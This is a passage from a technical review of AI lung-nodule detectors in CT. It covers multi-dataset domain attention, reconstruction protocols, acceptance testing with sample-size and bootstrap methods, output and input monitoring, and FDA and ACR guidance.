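A detector trained on several datasets can also learn to adjust itself to each image. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Universal Object Detection by Domain Attention*, built one detector for 11 datasets, including photographs of faces, traffic scenes and kitchens as well as DeepLesion. Their domain attention module works inside the network:

1. It averages each feature channel over the whole image, which gives one number per channel.
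2. Several small sets of layers, called adapters, each use these numbers to propose a scaling factor for every channel.
3. Another layer uses the same numbers to decide how much weight each adapter should have for this image.
4. The module combines the proposals and rescales the channels.

For channel $c$, the result is

$$\tilde{X}_c = \sigma\left(\sum_j w_j\, y_{j,c}\right) X_c$$

where $y_{j,c}$ is the proposal of adapter $j$, $w_j$ is its weight, and $\sigma$ limits the factor to between 0 and 1. Nobody has to tell the module where the image came from. The complete detector had only 1.3 times as many parameters as a detector for one dataset, and on average it outperformed 11 separate detectors. But DeepLesion was the only medical dataset, so this result says little about differences between CT scanners.

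Xu and colleagues adapted the idea to lung nodules in SGDA (slice grouped domain attention). Their module divides the 3D feature maps into groups of neighbouring slices, computes separate scaling factors for each group, and does this along all three axes. They trained it on three of the datasets described earlier, with these LUNA16-style scores:

| Detector | LUNA16 | Tianchi | Russian set | Average |
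|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate detector for each dataset | 77.71 | 68.23 | 37.19 | 61.04 |
| One detector, pooled data | 79.88 | 68.60 | 33.35 | 60.61 |
| One detector with domain attention | 82.63 | 73.29 | 38.50 | 64.80 |
| One detector with SGDA | 81.91 | 77.13 | 37.15 | 65.39 |

Pooling the data without a special module did not improve the average score. Domain attention added about four points, which suggests that adjusting to the image helps. SGDA, which is more complex, added only a further 0.6 points. That gain came entirely from Tianchi, and scores on the other two datasets fell. Tianchi has roughly 250 test nodules, so a four-point change there could easily be due to chance.

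On PN9, a much larger dataset, SGDA raised the average FROC score from 64.46 to 69.36, but the whole gain came from the three lowest false-positive rates. At 1, 2, 4 and 8 false positives per scan, average sensitivity was 78.4% without SGDA and 78.2% with it, so the result shows no benefit for a hospital that accepts one or more false marks per scan. At the three lower rates, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2 of a false positive per scan, SGDA's sensitivity was 57.63% at all three. One possible explanation is that many marks shared the highest confidence score, so no threshold could produce such low false-positive rates and the scoring software repeated the first available value.

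SGDA adds little computation, using 147 billion operations instead of 139 billion for the smaller datasets. Annotation is the greater burden. SGDA has a separate output layer for each dataset, so Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the detector on each new dataset before testing it there. With a fifth of the new dataset's training scans, or about 50 to 110 scans, SGDA scored 80.01 on LUNA16, 73.61 on Tianchi and 40.20 on the Russian set. The pooled detector without SGDA scored 78.11, 69.08 and 38.06 after the same fine-tuning. Both did better than a local detector trained on five times as many local scans. Training on other hospitals' data and then fine-tuning on a modest number of local scans therefore seems worthwhile, even without SGDA.

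Some newer detectors rely on the appearance of nodules instead. *GRIPNet* (2026) is designed around the observation that a nodule's brightness usually peaks at the centre and falls off in a roughly Gaussian curve. It reached a mean average precision of 91.6 to 97.9% on three benchmarks. The paper attributes the detector's stability across scanners to the physics of X-ray attenuation, but the brightness curve also depends on how the image was made. Thick slices blur it, and sharp kernels can add a bright rim at the edge. The detector could still perform worse on such images despite its high benchmark scores, so the claim needs to be tested on the same scans reconstructed with different settings.

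### Fixing the protocol

A hospital can avoid much of the problem by always using the same reconstruction kernel and slice thickness for the images it sends to the detector. This requires no retraining or annotation. Radiologists can keep their preferred images, because the scanner can reconstruct a second version for the detector from the same raw data.

In *Artificial intelligence as an independent reader of risk-dominant lung nodules*, choosing the medium-soft kernel instead of the sharp one more than doubled the product's sensitivity for scans with an important nodule. No other remedy described here has produced a comparable gain in a complete product. However, choosing the kernel only avoids a poor setting and cannot improve on the product's normal performance.

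Slice spacing also affects sensitivity. In *Reconstruction Interval Z-Phase Dependence of AI Detection Sensitivity in CT Lung Nodule Screening* (2026), a detector found 92.4% of nodules when the spacing was less than half the nodule's diameter, but 61.4% when the spacing was at least as large as the diameter. Part of this difference must come from nodule size, since small nodules are harder to find at any spacing. But at 5 mm spacing, changing only a nodule's position relative to the slices changed sensitivity by up to 17.6 percentage points. Keeping the spacing below half the diameter of the smallest important nodule, or less than 3 mm for a 6 mm nodule, would largely avoid this variation.

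Hospitals with several scanner models also need to choose equivalent kernels. *Quantitative CT reconstruction kernel harmonization for multi‐site lung cancer screening* matched kernels using a standard phantom that many hospitals already own for accreditation. The researchers aimed to give physicians consistent images and accurate nodule measurements, and did not test a detector.

Protocol control cannot change the dose of a finished scan or remove the extra noise in larger patients, and hospitals cannot reconstruct older scans again once the raw data are gone. Going from 5 mm to 1 mm slices also requires storing five times as many images. Hospitals still have to choose the right settings, and the manufacturer's recommendation may not be the best, as with the Fujifilm product.

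## Checking a detector in clinical use

After choosing a kernel and slice thickness, a hospital still has to check how well its detection product works with them. It usually cannot see the product's network or training data, so it has to test the product on scans with known lesions. It also has to repeat the test, because scanners, protocols and the product's software change.

### Acceptance testing

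The American College of Radiology, or ACR, and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM) issued recommendations for such checks in 2026, as a practice parameter for imaging AI. They recommend testing a product on local scans from a variety of manufacturers, scanner models and protocols, with ultra-low-dose images where appropriate, and agreeing beforehand on what counts as acceptable. They do not specify how many scans to use or how to compare protocols. For a nodule detector, a hospital could proceed as follows:

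1. List the protocols in use. Count recent chest scans by scanner, kernel, reconstruction algorithm, slice thickness and dose index, and find out which version of each scan reaches the product.
2. Collect local scans made with each common protocol, and have radiologists agree on the lesions in them.
3. Add a public dataset and some paired reconstructions.
4. Fix the operating point.
5. Run the product on everything, and compare sensitivity and false positives per scan between conditions.
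6. Write down which results would stop the product's use, and who decides.

A hospital should first test any protocol that the product's labelling doesn't list as acceptable. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews these products before sale. Its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) advises manufacturers to list compatible scanners and acceptable scanning protocols in the labelling, and to report performance for different equipment. The hospital should also test the recommended settings, since Fujifilm's product found more nodules on 1 mm slices than on the 5 mm slices the company recommends.

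Hospitals need to plan paired reconstructions in advance because they rarely keep raw data. The simplest way is to have technicians save a second reconstruction for the next hundred or so suitable patients. Radiologists then mark the lesions on the version with thinner slices and less noise and use the same marks for both, so that lesions hidden in the worse version still count.

The FDA recommends that the people who set the reference standard do not see the product's output. The hospital should still check afterwards any of the product's marks that match no lesion in the reference standard. In the study by Higashibori and colleagues, this check added eight nodules that two radiologists had missed. But it adds only lesions that the product found, which raises the product's sensitivity, so the hospital should calculate the result with and without the added lesions.

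Some products reject scans that they classify as poor quality. The FDA warns that these scans may really be the difficult cases, and recommends also calculating the result as if the product had failed on all of them. Suppose a test has 200 lesions, 20 of them in rejected scans, and the product finds 165 of the other 180. Its sensitivity is 92% on the accepted scans but could be as low as 83% overall. A product can also fail without rejecting anything, as Fujifilm's did when it made no marks at very low dose. The hospital should therefore check whether "no nodules" and "not processed" look different on the radiologist's screen.

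The test should use the threshold that radiologists will use. If the product exports its confidence scores, they are worth saving in case a new protocol needs a different threshold. The hospital should choose any new threshold on one group of patients and check it on another. Otherwise the threshold will partly fit chance features of the test scans, and the detector will seem more accurate than it is.

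*Does It Work, Help, and Stay?* (2025), a framework for introducing AI in radiology, puts a limited trial between this kind of offline test and full use, and includes later phases for assessing the tool's value and monitoring its performance. A limited trial can reveal practical faults that an offline test cannot, such as a scanner sending the detector the wrong reconstruction.

### How many lesions a test needs

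Suppose a product finds 90% of lesions under the familiar protocol, and the hospital wants to know if a new protocol lowers this to 80%. It wants 80% power, meaning that a real fall of this size would give a statistically significant result (at the usual 5% level) in 80% of such tests. If different patients supply the lesions for each protocol, the number needed per protocol is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (0.09 + 0.16)}{0.01} = 196$$

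where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two sensitivities, 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. The hospital therefore needs about 200 lesions per protocol, or 400 in all. Smaller falls take far more, with about 680 lesions per protocol for a fall from 90% to 85%.

Much of this number is needed because lesions differ in difficulty. One group may by chance contain more small, hazy nodules than the other, and the difference would look like an effect of the protocol. Paired reconstructions remove this problem because the same lesions appear in both versions. Lesions that the product finds in both, or misses in both, then contribute nothing to the difference. If $b$ is the share of lesions found only in the old version and $c$ is the share found only in the new one, the number needed is

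$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{b+c} + 0.84\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2}\right)^2}{(b-c)^2}$$

In every row of the table, sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%.

| Found only in the old version | Found only in the new version | Lesions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 77 |
| 12% | 2% | 108 |
| 15% | 5% | 155 |
| 18% | 8% | 202 |

The last row shows the case where results on the two versions are unrelated, so pairing does not reduce the number of lesions needed per protocol. A number nearer 100 is more realistic, because a product usually finds the same large, solid nodules in both versions. Radiologists also need to mark each lesion only once, which cuts their work from about 400 lesions to about 100.

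#### Several lesions in one patient

These formulas treat each lesion as separate evidence. But lesions in one patient share the same noise, breathing and lung disease, so a product tends to find or miss them together. If $\rho$ is the correlation between lesions in the same patient, $n$ lesions are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}, \qquad m = \frac{\sum m_i^2}{\sum m_i}$$

independent ones, where $m_i$ is the number of lesions in patient $i$. If all patients have the same number of lesions, $m$ is that number. If a few patients have very many, $m$ is much larger than the average.

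The 353 lesions in the study by Watanabe and colleagues averaged 3.5 per patient, but six patients had 138 of them. Even if the other lesions were spread evenly, $m$ would be about 10. If we assume a correlation of 0.3, the 353 lesions would provide only about as much information as 93 independent ones. A hospital gets more information from 100 patients with one or two lesions each than from 20 patients with ten each.

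For a paired comparison, $\rho$ describes whether detection results for lesions in the same patient tend to change together when the protocol changes. The 601 LUNA16 scans with nodules average two nodules each. At that rate, and with the same correlation of 0.3, the number of lesions needed rises from the 108 in the table to 140, from about 70 patients. It would rise further if the lesions were unevenly distributed among patients.

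Nobody knows $\rho$ before the test, but afterwards the hospital can use the bootstrap instead of the formula. The bootstrap is one of the methods that the FDA suggests for repeated observations from the same patient. A computer draws patients at random from the test set, allowing repeats, until it has as many as the original test had. It keeps all of each patient's lesions, in both versions, and recalculates the difference in sensitivity. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences give a confidence interval. Drawing individual lesions instead of patients would make the interval too narrow.

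#### Judging the result

The FDA generally does not accept an estimate alone as the main evidence that a product meets its target, and recommends comparing the target with a confidence limit. Suppose a hospital requires a sensitivity of at least 80%. A product that finds 45 of 50 independent lesions has a sensitivity of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval is 79 to 96%, so the test isn't enough to show that the product meets the requirement. If the product finds 180 of 200, the interval is 85 to 93%, and the product passes.

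The same reasoning applies to comparisons between protocols. A small test may find no significant difference only because it is small. The hospital should decide on the largest loss it would accept, perhaps five points, and approve the new protocol only if the confidence interval excludes a larger loss.

Testing many protocols also produces false alarms. With five separate comparisons at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23%. A hospital can reduce this risk by naming the one or two changes it cares about most, such as a planned switch to a new kernel, and treating the others as exploratory.

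### What a public dataset adds

A hospital can repeat a test on a public dataset with known labels at any time and compare its result with other hospitals'. The test is also a good check on the installation, because a surprisingly low score, such as the 45% in Soliman's test on 21 public scans, can be a sign of a set-up mistake.

Repeatability is most useful after a software update. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can submit a plan for future changes to a product when it applies for clearance. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application for each, so the product's behaviour may change while its clearance stays the same. If a hospital runs the old and new versions on the same scans with the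 same settings, any difference in the marks comes from the software. The ACR recommends that manufacturers notify customers before installing new versions, which would leave time for this test.

Public scans come from other hospitals' scanners, often older ones, and may have been in the product's training data. They also never change, so if a hospital switched to a sharp kernel, its product would still score the same on a public set such as LUNA16. A hospital can use public scans to check that the software still works as before, but it needs local scans to check whether the software suits its current images.

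### Monitoring outputs

Radiologists cannot mark every scan a second time to check a product, so monitoring relies on evidence that takes less work to collect. The ACR runs a national monitoring registry called Assess-AI. According to the ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs*, hospitals submit the product's results, the text of the radiologists' reports (without names), patient demographics and data about the images. A large language model extracts the findings from each report, such as whether the radiologist reported a haemorrhage. The registry then calculates how often the product and the report agree, and compares that rate with the rates at similar hospitals.

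When the ACR announced the practice parameter in 2026, it listed uses including brain haemorrhage, blood clots in the lungs, collapsed lung and neck fractures, but not lung nodules. A hospital could still apply the method to nodules, but it would need to choose its measure carefully.

Overall agreement between the product and the reports changes little when sensitivity falls, because most scans have no important finding. Suppose 20% of scans contain a nodule, the reports are always right, and the product classifies 90% of scans correctly both with and without nodules. If its sensitivity falls to 80%, overall agreement drops only from 90% to 88%. Detecting that drop with 80% power would take about 3,800 scans before it and 3,800 after. If the hospital counts only scans whose reports mention a nodule, it needs about 200 of them in each period, or about 1,000 scans in total per period. The hospital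 should therefore calculate agreement separately for scans with and without reported nodules.

Real reports are less reliable than this. The ACR calls the extracted findings "surrogate ground truth" because a language model infers them and can make mistakes. Radiologists also don't list every small nodule. The most serious problem for a detection product is that radiologists may have seen its marks before writing the report. If the product misses a nodule and the radiologist then overlooks it too, the registry counts this as agreement.

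Simple counts of the product's output avoid some of these problems and don't require reports. A hospital can track the number of marks per scan, the share of scans with no marks and the share of nodules given each label, separately for each scanner and protocol. In the phantom tests by Tsuchiya and colleagues, Fujifilm's product went from about four false marks per scan to none when it failed. Counting marks would reveal such a change almost at once.

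A hospital could also have detected the failure of AVIEW LCS with a sharp kernel by counting the scans it flagged, though not by counting the nodules it found, since that number hardly changed. Based on the sensitivities and specificities that Mao and colleagues reported, the product flagged about 110 of the 300 scans with the medium-soft kernel and about 52 with the sharp one, a fall from 37% to 17%. In a sample of 100 scans, chance would normally move the share by no more than about 9 points in either direction. A hospital should therefore monitor every output that affects a patient's care, including both the boxes and the final classification.

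A hospital can compare its scanners to check whether healthier patients explain a fall in these counts. If the rate falls on only one scanner while patients are assigned to scanners in the usual way, healthier patients are a less likely explanation. The hospital can then test whether the new setting is responsible by rerunning the product on the same scans reconstructed with the old and new settings.

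### Monitoring inputs

A hospital can also check the images themselves, which may give an earlier warning. Assess-AI does some of this by recording equipment, protocols and software versions. Soliman argues that these records are not enough because the image header may omit the change that matters, and proposes measuring the pixels directly.

His pixel fingerprint consists of four numbers, calculated on small patches of tissue:

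- the strength of the noise (its standard deviation)
- the sharpness of the brightness gradients
- the ratio of high-frequency to low-frequency detail
- the correlation between neighbouring pixels

A classifier using the four numbers distinguished reconstructions of patient scans with an area under the curve (AUC) of about 0.95. It also distinguished filtered back projection from iterative reconstruction on a phantom, with an AUC of 0.91 at the weakest iterative setting and 0.99 at the strongest. The header's kernel tag could not distinguish the phantom images because it was "STANDARD" for all of them.

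The phantom result is good evidence that a kernel tag can miss a change of reconstruction algorithm. All the phantom images used the same kernel, so the tag was correct. The result is weaker evidence against headers in general, because another field might record the algorithm, and a hospital would have to check for one. The patients' scans were made with the Siemens kernels B30f and B80f, and scanners normally write these names into the kernel tag, so a hospital could probably have told the two apart without analysing any pixels. Reading the header takes little effort and should come first, with the fingerprint as a check for changes that the header leaves out.

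A classifier with an AUC of 0.95 can also still make many errors on single scans. If its scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of ordinary scans catches about 75% of the altered ones. If 10 of 1,000 scans have the wrong kernel, the hospital would get 7 or 8 correct alarms and about 50 false ones.

The fingerprint is much better suited to detecting a lasting change on one scanner. Under the same assumption, the change of kernel shifts the average score by 2.3 standard deviations. Averaging ten scans from different patients divides the chance variation by $\sqrt{10}$, so the shift becomes more than 7 standard deviations. Smaller changes, such as switching between two similar soft-tissue kernels, would take more scans to detect.

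To use a fingerprint, a hospital needs a reference for what is normal. It cannot use the product's training data, but it can use the scans from its own acceptance test. One standard measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

$$D^2 = (x - \mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x - \mu)$$

where $x$ is the fingerprint of the new scan, $\mu$ is the average fingerprint of the tested scans, and $\Sigma$ describes how the four numbers vary among those scans and with each other. A large distance means that the hospital has not tested the product on images like this one. The reference may have to be different for each manufacturer, because Soliman showed that kernel changes look similar across manufacturers only inside the detector's network, and has not yet confirmed this for the pixel fingerprint.

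### Does an unusual image mean that the detector will fail?

Researchers call an image that differs from a model's training data out-of-distribution. Highton and colleagues review ways to recognise such images. Some use the network's internal features to calculate the Mahalanobis distance, which requires access to the network. Others use the model's confidence scores, which a product may not display. Highton and colleagues note that methods based on confidence have limited accuracy on ordinary photographs and do significantly worse in medical segmentation.

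Even a perfect method would only identify unusual images, and the evidence suggests that many of them are harmless. In Soliman's paired scans, the fingerprint changed clearly with the kernel, but the detector's confidence did not change significantly. An alarm would have wrongly warned of missed nodules, though it would have been a useful warning about measured size, since 5.2% of the nodules crossed a size threshold. Missed nodules were too rare in his study to show whether the fingerprint predicts them.

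Jin, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *A quality assurance framework for real-time monitoring of deep learning segmentation models*, studied more directly how unusual images relate to model failure. They tested 19 models that outline parts of the heart in CT scans for radiotherapy. They reconstructed 20 patients' raw data with different fields of view, slice thicknesses from 1.5 to 5 mm and seven other kernels. None of these changes significantly affected the outlines. Added noise lowered the Dice score of the 18 convolutional networks by 0.07 to 0.41 but did not significantly affect the one transformer.

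Slice thickness may still impair nodule detection despite these results. Heart chambers are centimetres across, and the researchers resampled every scan to 2 mm voxels, so partial volume had little effect on them. The results show that a warning system has to learn which changes harm a particular model.

Jin and colleagues built such a system without using the inner workings of the models. For each scan, it calculates four numbers:

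1. An autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code, measures how similar the scan is to ordinary scans.
2. The average brightness of the heart shows whether the patient received contrast agent.
3. A filter removes noise from the scan, and the size of the difference gives the noise level.
4. A second autoencoder, trained on correct outlines, measures how much the model's outline resembles a normal heart.

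The researchers used 120 patients with known outlines to learn how these numbers relate to each model's accuracy, then tested the predictions on 61 others. The predicted Dice scores were off by 0.041 on average. This is useful because the system estimated accuracy for individual patients without a new manual outline.

A nodule detector would be harder to monitor in this way. A heart has a predictable shape and position, so a bad outline is easy to recognise, but a nodule can be almost anywhere in the lung, and a missed one leaves no output to examine. The image measurements could still help if the hospital used its acceptance test to calculate sensitivity at each noise level and each slice thickness. It could then send a warning only for conditions in which the product missed more lesions in that test. Until it has those results, an unusual image is a reason to test the product on similar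 scans, but not evidence that the product has failed.

An image can also look ordinary even when the detector is likely to fail on it. For example, a fingerprint calculated on small patches of tissue will not change much if a hospital starts seeing more patients with faint ground-glass nodules. Input monitoring therefore cannot replace regular checks against known lesions.

### When to stop using a product

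The ACR recommends deciding in advance who has authority to take a product offline. The only specific criteria it suggests for doing so concern children, such as a marked fall in performance for them or repeated routing of their scans to the wrong product. A hospital has to write its own criteria for nodule detection in adults.

A hospital could test the product each month on a sample of 50 lesions that radiologists identified without its help, and stop using it if it misses more than a set number. The next table compares two limits using the binomial distribution, assuming the lesions are independent.

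| Stop if the product misses | False alarms at 90% sensitivity | Chance per month of detecting a fall to 80% | Average time to detect the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more of 50 | one in 41 months | 56% | 1.8 months |
| 12 or more of 50 | one in 26 years | 29% | 3.5 months |

The stricter limit detects the problem in about half the time but produces a false alarm every three or four years. That seems a reasonable trade-off, since a false alarm only means that radiologists work without the product while someone investigates. Clustered lesions would make false alarms more frequent than the table shows.

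Some events justify pausing the product without waiting for a sample. If a scanner begins sending images with a kernel or slice thickness that the hospital has never tested, the hospital can pause the product for that scanner alone. It can then either send the product images reconstructed with the tested settings or test the new settings. A sudden drop in marks per scan warrants the same response.

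### Professional and legal requirements

The ACR's council approved the practice parameter on 5 May 2026, and it took effect on 1 October. Besides acceptance testing, the ACR recommends participating in a registry such as Assess-AI and monitoring the product continuously, with regular reports on accuracy, drift and subgroup performance. It recommends that medical physicists assess how changes in protocol or equipment affect the product. It also expects doctors who use the product to understand how scanner settings may affect the results.

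The practice parameter is professional advice, and the ACR states that it does not set a legal standard of care. It may still carry some weight in court. The ACR cites a judge in an Arizona case who wrote, in a concurring opinion, that published standards from medical organisations can help determine a doctor's duty to a patient. Hospitals that follow the recommended practices can earn a voluntary ACR designation called ARCH-AI. According to AuntMinnie's *SIIM*, the ACR expects its council to approve a formal accreditation programme in spring 2027.

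The FDA's main document on robustness, a draft dated 7 January 2025, is addressed to manufacturers. The FDA recommends that they test how well a product performs under reasonably foreseeable changes in its input, to an extent that depends on the risk. They should also report performance at different operating points, and supply monitoring tools and instructions if safe use depends on monitoring by the hospital. These recommendations are not binding, and the FDA marks the draft as not for implementation. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the guidance was still a draft in October 2026, but that finalising it is one of the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. In the previous year it was on the FDA's lower-priority list.

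Before then, a hospital can ask the manufacturer for the information the draft describes, most importantly the results for each scanner type, kernel and slice thickness. If the manufacturer has no such results, the hospital has to do those tests itself.

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to keep monitoring their products after sale, and the AI Act sets accuracy and robustness requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. The ACR lists both among the rules that may apply to a hospital's use of AI, and recommends consulting a healthcare lawyer about the details.
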